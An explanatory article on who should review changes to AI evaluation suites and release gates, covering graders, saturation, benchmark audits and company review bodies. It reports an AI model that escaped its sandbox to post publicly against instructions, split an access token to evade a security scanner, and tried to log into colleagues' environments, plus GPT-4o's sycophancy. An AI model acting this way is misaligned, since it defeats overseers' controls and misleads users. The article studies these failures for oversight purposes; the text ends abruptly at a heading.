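# Who should review AI evaluation suites before release gates change

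## What is an evaluation gate, and how can it change?

An evaluation gate is a rule that ties a decision about an AI model to the model's results on a set of tests. Developers of large AI models use gates to decide whether to train a model further, let their own staff use it, or release it. The tests may cover dangers, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or ordinary conduct, such as whether a customer-service agent keeps to its instructions. The major developers describe at least some of their gates in published safety frameworks.

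A model can pass a gate because it has become safer, or because somebody changed the tests, the grading or the required result while the model stayed the same. Such changes are often improvements, since AI tests contain errors and go out of date fast. But a developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to conclude that its own tests are too strict. This raises the question of who else should review a change before it takes effect. The options are other staff in the company, specialists in what the test covers, people the model will affect, outside assessors or a public authority.

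### The parts of a gate

The smallest part of an evaluation suite is a test item, or task, which consists of an input for the model and a way of judging the output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the logic that scores the output a grader. A grader may be a program that checks for an exact answer, a second AI model that applies written criteria, or a person. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. An evaluation suite usually contains several benchmarks, their graders, and the conditions in which they run.

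Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that designers use benchmarks to represent broader abilities, such as reasoning, that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its designers had in mind.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's ability. A model that fails a task with a plain prompt may succeed with a search tool and ten attempts. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, recommends testing versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions, because a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge. A low score on a dangerous-capability test may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that the testers put in too little effort.

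The pass mark is the score or level of evidence at which the gate opens or closes. It seldom follows directly from the data. The Frontier Model Forum considers choosing what level of performance is worrying to be among the hardest parts of the work. In biology, developers often use human experts as a reference point. If a novice using the model still does far worse than an expert on the key technical tasks, developers can treat that as evidence that a barrier to misuse remains.

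The way a company counts attempts also matters. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A company checking a booking agent's reliability should use the lower figure, but one worried about cyberattacks should use the higher figure, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

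Some engineers use "gate" more strictly. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) defines a gate as a suite that developers declare before they build the feature it protects, specific enough for a measurement to refute, and written as code that returns pass or fail. Few gates on the most capable models meet this definition. The Frontier Model Forum instead describes an analysis that combines test results with expert judgement, so more parts of the process can change.

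### Running tests, reviewing tests and approving a release

People often treat three jobs as one, though they require different skills and authority. Testers run the suite and record the results. Methodology reviewers examine whether the suite was a sensible way to test the system. Decision-makers approve or refuse the release and are accountable for any remaining risk.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers of the largest models keep their testing teams separate from the teams that build the models, and that some add dedicated methodology reviewers. Companies may also separate testers from the people who make the go/no-go decision, so that testers face less direct project pressure. The Forum represents the developers and gives no counts, so its report is better evidence of what they consider good practice than of how common that practice is.

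The distinction matters when a company announces that outsiders "tested" a model. An outside laboratory that reruns the developer's suite and gets the same score has confirmed the score, but if the grader marks correct answers wrong, the laboratory will have reproduced the mistake. A reviewer can also find the suite sound without agreeing that the remaining risk is worth taking. Guidance on these jobs is uneven, and a reviewer in 2026 has no settled standard to check a suite against. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, covers automated evaluations but leaves out how to build them and how to interpret the results. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

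### What can change

The simplest way to change a gate is to change its test items. A developer may add scenarios to cover a new danger, remove ones that no longer resemble real use, or correct wrong answer keys, which subject specialists often find. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on all of many attempts, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model.

Changes to the grader and to elicitation can move a score just as far. When Anthropic first ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research, the model scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model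 use tools and act in steps), the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point gain came from the fixes and how much from the new scaffold. The correction still looks well founded, but on a dangerous-capability test it would have counted against release, because a high score on such a test indicates greater danger.

Even elicitation done without mistakes needs updating, because outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model, often soon after its release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for such gains or treating results as valid for a limited time.

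A developer may move the pass mark because it has learned more about what a score means. For example, a trial in which novices attempt a realistic task with and without the model can show that the old mark on a quicker test was too high or too low. If the mark is defined in words, editing them can also move it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced a Google DeepMind threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research. The earlier text gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the later text refers only to "historical rates". The new wording might suit a quantity that is hard to measure, but it makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

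Retiring a test is reasonable once it is saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple model of why. They write a system's score as

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B},$$

where $q$ is its true quality, $\xi$ a systematic bias (from having seen the test questions in training, say), $\epsilon$ random noise and $B$ the validity of the benchmark. Validity is a sum over the items:

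$$B = \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j - c)(1 - z_j).$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the weight of item $j$, $\theta_j$ its difficulty, $c$ the ability of the best current models and $z_j$ the item's exposure to leaks or to deliberate optimisation. The function $\phi$ peaks where difficulty matches ability. As models improve, $c$ exceeds the difficulty of more items, $B$ shrinks, and the noise in the score grows; halving $B$ quadruples the variance of the noise. These results follow from the form of $\phi$, which Esposito and Zhang assume but do not estimate.

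Their model is about telling the best systems apart, but a gate has a different purpose. Suppose a test checks whether an agent refuses to leak passwords. The developer wants a score of 100% and should keep the test after reaching it, because a later model might do worse. Anthropic recommends keeping such regression tests, with pass rates near 100%, for this reason. Saturation undermines a gate when the developer relied on failure as proof that the model lacked a dangerous skill. Once the model solves every item, the developer must use a harder test, find other evidence, or admit that the model may have the skill.

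According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated for Claude Opus 4.6. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to rule out that the model could automate AI research. Replacing a score with expert judgement can be sound when no test is hard enough, and people who work with a model daily notice things that a benchmark does not cover. But the lowest answer available on the survey's key question covered every probability below 50%, so the survey was poorly suited to showing that something is very unlikely. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, agreed that the risk was very low based on further evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of the model.

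Finally, a developer can keep the test and the pass mark the same but change what happens after a given result. A failure that used to block release might now lead to extra monitoring instead. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, separates mandatory gates from diagnostic metrics that engineers use for debugging. Moving a test from the mandatory group to the diagnostic one removes it from the release decision, although the test still runs and its score may appear in a report. The developer may have a good reason for the change, such as finding that the test predicts nothing about real use.

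### OpenAI's tests from incidents

A case from July 2026 shows why a rule against changing the suite would be a bad idea. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The existing pre-deployment tests had missed several kinds of bad behaviour, which staff saw only once they began using the model under monitoring.

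In one incident, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one worked for about an hour until it found a hole in the sandbox, then posted its result. In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner did not detect the whole token.

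OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests from the failures it had observed. It also trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company restored limited access.

The case for adding these items is very strong, because the old suite had missed real failures and the new items made the gate harder to pass. The evidence that the new gate is adequate is weaker, because OpenAI gives no failure rates and replaying known incidents is a weak test for unknown ones. OpenAI also describes the misaligned actions that the safeguards still missed as low-severity, without naming who made that judgement. In one of them, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees'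 computing environments without a good reason. A reviewer might accept or reject the low-severity label, and that choice would affect whether the safeguards looked good enough.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a suite of 200 scenarios and a release gate that lets a model fail at most 5% of them. A new model fails 14, or 7%, so it doesn't pass. The table gives three changes that would let it pass. All the figures here are invented.

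| Change | Scenarios | Failures | Failure rate | Limit | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 5% | Shut |
| Drop 20 items as faulty, 9 of them failures | 180 | 5 | 2.8% | 5% | Open |
| Add 200 items that the model handles | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 5% | Open |
| Raise the limit | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 8% | Open |

The 20 dropped items include nine of the model's 14 failures. If faults had nothing to do with results, 20 items picked from the 200 would include one or two. The difference could be innocent, because a broken item makes a good model fail. But the same pattern would appear if staff had searched the 14 failures closely for excuses to drop them and only glanced at the 186 passes. A record of how staff searched, and whether they applied the same standard to items the model passed, would settle the question.

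The 200 new scenarios are clearly easier for this model than the old ones. At a true failure rate of 7%, a run of 200 without a failure would be almost impossible. The new scenarios may still be relevant, since the old suite may have consisted of rare emergencies while the new items reflect everyday use. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the uncertainty of scores, and such a model would show the difference in difficulty. Whether everyday cases should dilute emergencies depends on the purpose of the gate.

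An 8% limit may be fine if a failure is a clumsy reply but indefensible if it is a leaked password. For safety-critical uses, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* mentions tolerated rates of catastrophic error below 0.1%. A suite of 200 cases is too small to check that, since a single failure is already 0.5%.

Chance also makes both scores uncertain. If the original scenarios are a random sample of the situations the model will meet, 14 failures in 200 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 4% to 11% (a 95% interval), and 5 in 180 with a rate of about 1% to 6%. Both ranges include the 5% limit, so neither result firmly establishes whether the true rate is above or below it. Each of the three changes could be right, but no one can tell from the new score whether it is.

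### Why ask someone else?

A team can solve part of the problem itself by writing down its rule for promoting a new version before the first comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this and warns that a threshold moved after the result becomes "an explanation for a decision already made". The Frontier Model Forum sees the same benefit in preregistration, where testers document their methods and scoring in advance. It adds that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover the flaws in an experiment only while running it. With CORE-Bench, for example, a strict ban on later changes would have preserved a grader that rejected correct answers. Some changes will therefore come after the result, and someone has to judge them.

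There are three reasons to want a reviewer from outside the team, and a reviewer who satisfies one may not satisfy the others.

The most obvious reason to use outside reviewers is their knowledge. A virologist may spot an error in an answer key that a software engineer would miss. Do outside reviewers find real faults that the developer's staff missed?

A launch date can give a team an incentive to believe in a change it knows is weak. Do reviewers with nothing to gain from the launch reach different verdicts, and does the developer act on them?

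Even if a team were expert and disinterested, its legitimacy would still be an issue, because a pass mark determines how much risk other people bear. Who is entitled to choose between 5% and 8%, and does giving those people a say change the decision?

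## Which staff inside the company should review a change?

The people who built a test usually know most about its faults. They may also work on the model whose release depends on it, which could bias their review. The company therefore has to decide what to ask of them and what to leave to colleagues with less at stake.

### What insiders know

If a developer wants to drop 20 test questions because the model may have seen them in training, staff with access to the training data can search it for those questions. Outsiders without that access have to guess from odd patterns in the scores.

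Staff also learn about failures first. OpenAI employees saw a model disguise an access token to get past a security scanner, and they knew what the next suite should include before anyone outside the company had heard of the incident.

It also helps to include a reviewer who remembers why a test was built, because people may later use its score for a purpose its designers never intended. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, distinguishes automated tests from "deep dives", which are slower studies that may involve outside experts or laboratory work. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. If a later team wants to treat such a test as final proof, a reviewer who remembers its original purpose can object.

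In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it still lists the shortfalls on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. They had replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy with others, although under one reading, the policy's text had to be changed first. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer described in the policy. An outsider who saw only the scores would have been unlikely to find any of these shortfalls.

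### The pressures on them

Anthropic concluded that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk. One of its remedies was to extend the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that the extra days it took past the deadline had produced better elicitation and that a tight schedule led to rushed work. That may well be right, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had missed.

A launch date adds to this problem. Engineers can fix a broken grader found two months before launch without disrupting the schedule, but fixing one found the day before may delay the launch. Loyalty to a test has less predictable effects, because it can keep a strict test in place as easily as a lax one. Someone who spent months building a suite may defend it after it has stopped being useful, or resist a correction that would invalidate published scores. These pressures are common in workplaces, but it is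 hard for outsiders to measure how much they affect decisions about AI tests.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. Early involvement helps because a reviewer can fix a test before anyone has a result to protect. But one manager now answers for both research progress and safety objections, and a reviewer of a late gate change may have to tell that manager that the model has failed.

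### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a launch in which its own testers' judgement conflicted with its metrics. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

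OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account of the update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

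Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use stored datasets instead of live users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, so the test partly checked the model against the same kind of signal that had helped train it. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it will do well in both training and the A/B test.

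The remaining check was informal, with experienced model designers talking to the new version in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

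OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Until then, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when an A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. The post appeared four days after the rollback began, so it is evidence of what OpenAI intended, not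 of how the new rules worked.

### Should the testers have been able to stop it?

The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. On this view, the company had the right warning but gave it too little weight. The mistake may instead have been the lack of a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's own Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and a suite that measured it might have stopped the launch without anyone having to rely on vibe checks.

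Both readings have some merit, but a missing test can't be the whole explanation. Staff can only write a test for a fault that somebody has noticed, and before the launch only the testers' unease, which was vague, correctly suggested a problem. OpenAI gives no figures for how often testers felt the same way about updates that turned out to be fine, and without them nobody can tell how reliable their unease was.

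Suppose, for example, that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. In 20 updates they will raise on average 0.8 correct warnings and 3.8 false ones, so only about one warning in six is correct. If every warning blocked an update, the company would lose nearly five sound updates for each faulty one it stopped. But if a warning only delayed the update for a few days, while staff tried to work out what felt wrong and test for it, the delay would do little harm compared with a failed launch to hundreds of millions of people.

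The episode therefore supports letting expert testers pause a launch, but it is weaker support for giving them a permanent veto. A pause might have been enough in April 2025, because staff could have sent the old and new versions the same messages from users with bad plans or angry moods and compared the replies.

Staff opinion also needs much more support when it opens a gate than when it shuts one, because a mistaken pause wastes time, but a mistaken all-clear can release a dangerous model. A tester's unease can shut a gate that would open on the metrics alone. Anthropic instead used its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 as grounds for ruling out a danger. OpenAI used judgement in the cautious direction in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that test results and expert assessments together led the company to conclude that it could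 not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model.

### The internal review bodies

OpenAI's main internal reviewer for severe risks is its Safety Advisory Group. The group examines test results and safeguards related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so it would not normally review a change to a chatbot's personality. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members and the chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the group consisted of OpenAI staff and that the framework did not name them.

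The group's role is advisory. It can recommend a release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or the designated person then makes the final decision, and may do so without the group's participation. OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Its newest member is Paul Christiano, who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

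OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. OpenAI does not commit in the framework to recording disagreement among members. Because the chair makes any final decision for the group, an evenly split group could send the chief executive a single recommendation that doesn't mention the split.

These rules come from the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, still refers readers to them for details of how the company decides on releases. The rules may not last, because Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework in August 2026.

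Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at version 3.3 since May 2026, relies on Risk Reports, in which the company explains the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The policy describes its current governance commitments as similar to the previous ones, which included an older version's promise to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named post for carrying out the policy.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body most independent of Anthropic's management. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. If Anthropic justifies a release partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the report,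 according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy and, since February 2026, make informal inquiries about possible ones. This protection is useful, but it doesn't provide a record of dissent, because an engineer who thinks a new grader is too lenient has a professional disagreement to report rather than a breach.

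Google DeepMind works through internal councils. Its February 2025 framework named an AGI Safety Council among the bodies that would approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. That version did not list members or specify who could overrule them. Google has since updated the framework to cover manipulation and misalignment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety.

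The review powers that OpenAI and Anthropic have published cover large items, such as a framework, a risk report or a release. Many gate changes are much smaller. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but an engineer can loosen a grader without changing the framework. The group receives the new score in a report, along with any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret it. It will learn about the looser grader only if the staff who write the report consider the change noteworthy.

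### A checklist from banking

Banks had a similar problem long before AI developers did. They use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the staff who build a model may not want to hear that it is wrong. In 2011 US bank supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who could identify a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. These reviewers needed the technical competence to find faults, incentives to report them and the influence to have them corrected. The incentives depended on pay, company culture and separation from the developers, while the influence came from formal authority, standing in the company and support from senior managers.

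The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that document on 17 April 2026 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", as American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes. Neither version bound AI developers, but the three conditions are still a good checklist because a reviewer who lacks any one of them is likely to fail.

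GPT-4o's testers were competent but lacked influence. They had enough experience to sense a problem and mentioned it, but OpenAI gave their remarks less weight than the user trial.

The expertise a reviewer needs depends on what has changed. A senior committee may be able to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable but be unlikely to notice that a grader rejects correct answers. Somebody trained in questionnaire design would probably have noticed faster than another AI researcher that the lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey was too broad. OpenAI's advisory group can consult independent experts, which helps, but the framework doesn't name the group's members, so outsiders can't judge the group's own expertise.

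That group's incentives are a more serious weakness. Its members owe their seats to the executive whose decisions they review, and need that executive's approval to stay another year. OpenAI wants the short terms to bring in fresh perspectives, and they may, but they also let an executive drop a difficult reviewer without dismissing anyone.

Directors are in a better position. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. One requires directors of the new corporation to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, considers this concession the most important. It may free directors from commercial pressure, but they seldom see changes to individual graders.

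The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. This would address an obvious weakness, but the group's veto would be less useful if the chief executive still chose its members. Letting the board committee appoint and remove them would do more for their independence. The chief executive could then keep the final decision, provided they gave the board written reasons for any override.

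The best internal reviewer for an ordinary gate change is probably a technically able colleague whose team and manager aren't waiting for the launch. The author of the test should explain why it exists and what the change would do, but shouldn't approve the change. The reviewer needs the power to hold the change until someone senior has read their objection.

### Who owns the decision?

Adding reviewers can weaken each one's sense of responsibility. If an engineer, an advisory group and a board committee all look at a change, each may assume that another has checked the details. If the change turns out badly, each can point to the others' approval.

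Dividing expertise among teams can have the same effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI moved these assessments to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI disputes the account. If it is accurate, each risk has a clear owner, who may know the subject better than a general team. But no single team sees all the risks, so nobody may be responsible for reviewing a change that affects several of them, such as a new way of counting attempts.

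The usual reply is that advising and deciding are separate jobs, so ten people can review a change while one person approves it and answers for the result. OpenAI's framework already works this way on paper. It makes the chief executive or a designated person responsible for every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

The public rarely learns who that person was. In its account of the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI openly admits the mistake but says "we" made the choice and names nobody. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also has not disclosed who decided to slow down Astra in August 2026. Companies have some reason to protect employees from public blame, and a name doesn't have to be public to be useful. If the internal record of a gate change names the person who approved it and includes the objections that person had read, colleagues and directors can later ask why the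 change went through.

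## What do subject specialists find in AI tests?

The clearest evidence that subject specialists help comes from audits of published tests. In each of four audits from 2025 and 2026, reviewers found serious faults in well-known coding, mathematics or science benchmarks, although earlier experts had already looked at the questions. People are more likely to publish an audit that finds errors, so these four may not be typical. Still, a developer who says that part of a test is broken could easily be right.

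### Two coding tests

SWE-bench is a 2023 benchmark of real problems in open-source Python software. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. It writes its own fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, with three judging each one independently. OpenAI kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

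OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

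The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8% of problems, the tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.

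The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had struggled with, where faults are most likely. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share of faulty problems in the whole set would be about 16%. OpenAI did not audit those 362, and they may have the opposite fault, with tests so weak that a bad fix passes. Auditing only the problems a model fails will mostly reveal faults that lower its score.

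OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because developers advertise their models with these scores and an unfair test made its own models look worse. But the same tests applied to its competitors, and OpenAI had helped to create the set it was criticising. It also published evidence that its own scores were too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a detail from the software's release notes that it needed to pass the tests. Models from Anthropic and Google could also recite parts of problems or their solutions.

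OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews then examined them. In one, AI agents ran the code and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

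The engineers were better at finding tests that let incomplete work through. They named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Such faults raise a model's score, so a developer that wants to advertise its model has less reason to look for them. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of these passes were probably incomplete fixes that weak tests missed. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement missing from its instructions.

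The 30% estimate also depends on the filter. OpenAI doesn't report that engineers checked any of the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true share could be higher. Checking a random sample of those tasks would have provided an estimate of how many faults the filter missed.

These errors matter for release gates because OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. If a gate checks for dangerous hacking skills, a test that rejects correct work could understate those skills and let through a model that should have been stopped.

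### Mathematics and science questions

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard problems written and vetted by mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs it with funding from OpenAI. At release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025), Epoch reported that 2% of the problems had known, uncorrected errors, and assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious.

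The real figure was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review before correcting any. A month later it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of problems. This count may include smaller mistakes than the original 7% did, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

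The errors also weaken a conclusion that Epoch AI drew from the old set. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of its main problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that repeated attempts would not raise that figure above 70%. After allowing for 10% faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond current models. If about 40% of the problems had errors, faulty questions could account for all of that 20%.

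Epoch's finding is more believable because it was auditing its own product and admitted that its earlier estimates were badly wrong. The correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements. A customer choosing between two models would therefore have lost little by using the old version. But a release gate compares one model with a fixed pass mark, so an error that affects every model equally can still produce the wrong decision.

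The fourth audit concerned Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images, using one of its own agents and independent specialists. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

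FutureHouse had two interests in this result. A wrong answer key lowers its agents' scores, and an audit that finds many errors advertises the agent that helped find them. Phan and colleagues had the opposite interest because they were defending their own exam. They ran their own check and revised their paper by September 2025. They put expert disagreement at about 18% for a subset of health-related questions, or 25% under a looser rule for counting a disagreement. Much of the gap between the two sides therefore comes from how they counted objections.

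The way the organisers chose the questions probably made errors more common. They wanted questions that the best models of the time got wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people each submit a question, that 50 of the official answers are wrong, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The organisers discard those 760 questions and keep the remaining 190 sound ones, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. These figures are invented, but any test that selects for difficulty in this way will have the same problem, including one that a company builds to replace a saturated test.

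The exam's original reviewers were also experts. But they spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers did not require a full accuracy check, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In five minutes, a biologist can tell whether a question looks sensible but may not have time to find the paper that contradicts its answer. About a month after announcing the exam, Scale AI also offered rewards to anyone who reported a major error. FutureHouse still found many faults later that year, so offering rewards did not replace paying people to check the questions one by one.

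### A correct question can still be a poor test

A test can measure the wrong thing even when every answer in its key is correct. A virologist might accept all the answers in a multiple-choice test about viruses and still object to using it in a release gate on biological weapons, because the hard part of the work may be noticing why a laboratory procedure has failed. This is a problem of construct validity, and correcting individual questions won't solve it.

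Somebody who has trained doctors will know what a medical exam leaves out when it is used to test AI. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* that doctors sit their board exams at the end of medical school. A doctor's passing score therefore comes on top of years of training. A model may get the same score with none of that experience, so the exam alone is much weaker evidence that it can do a doctor's job.

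Many test designers do not define what they are measuring clearly enough for a specialist to check it. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They found no definition of what the benchmark claimed to measure in 21.7% of cases, and statistical testing of the benchmark itself in only 16.0%. Nearly every paper had some weakness in construct validity. These figures come from the summary in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026).

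Missing definitions make gate changes hard to review. If a developer wants to remove 20 questions as irrelevant to "dangerous biological knowledge", a specialist needs to know what the developer meant by that phrase. Without a definition, the specialist can judge whether each question is accurate but not whether it belongs in the test.

### Specialists as authors

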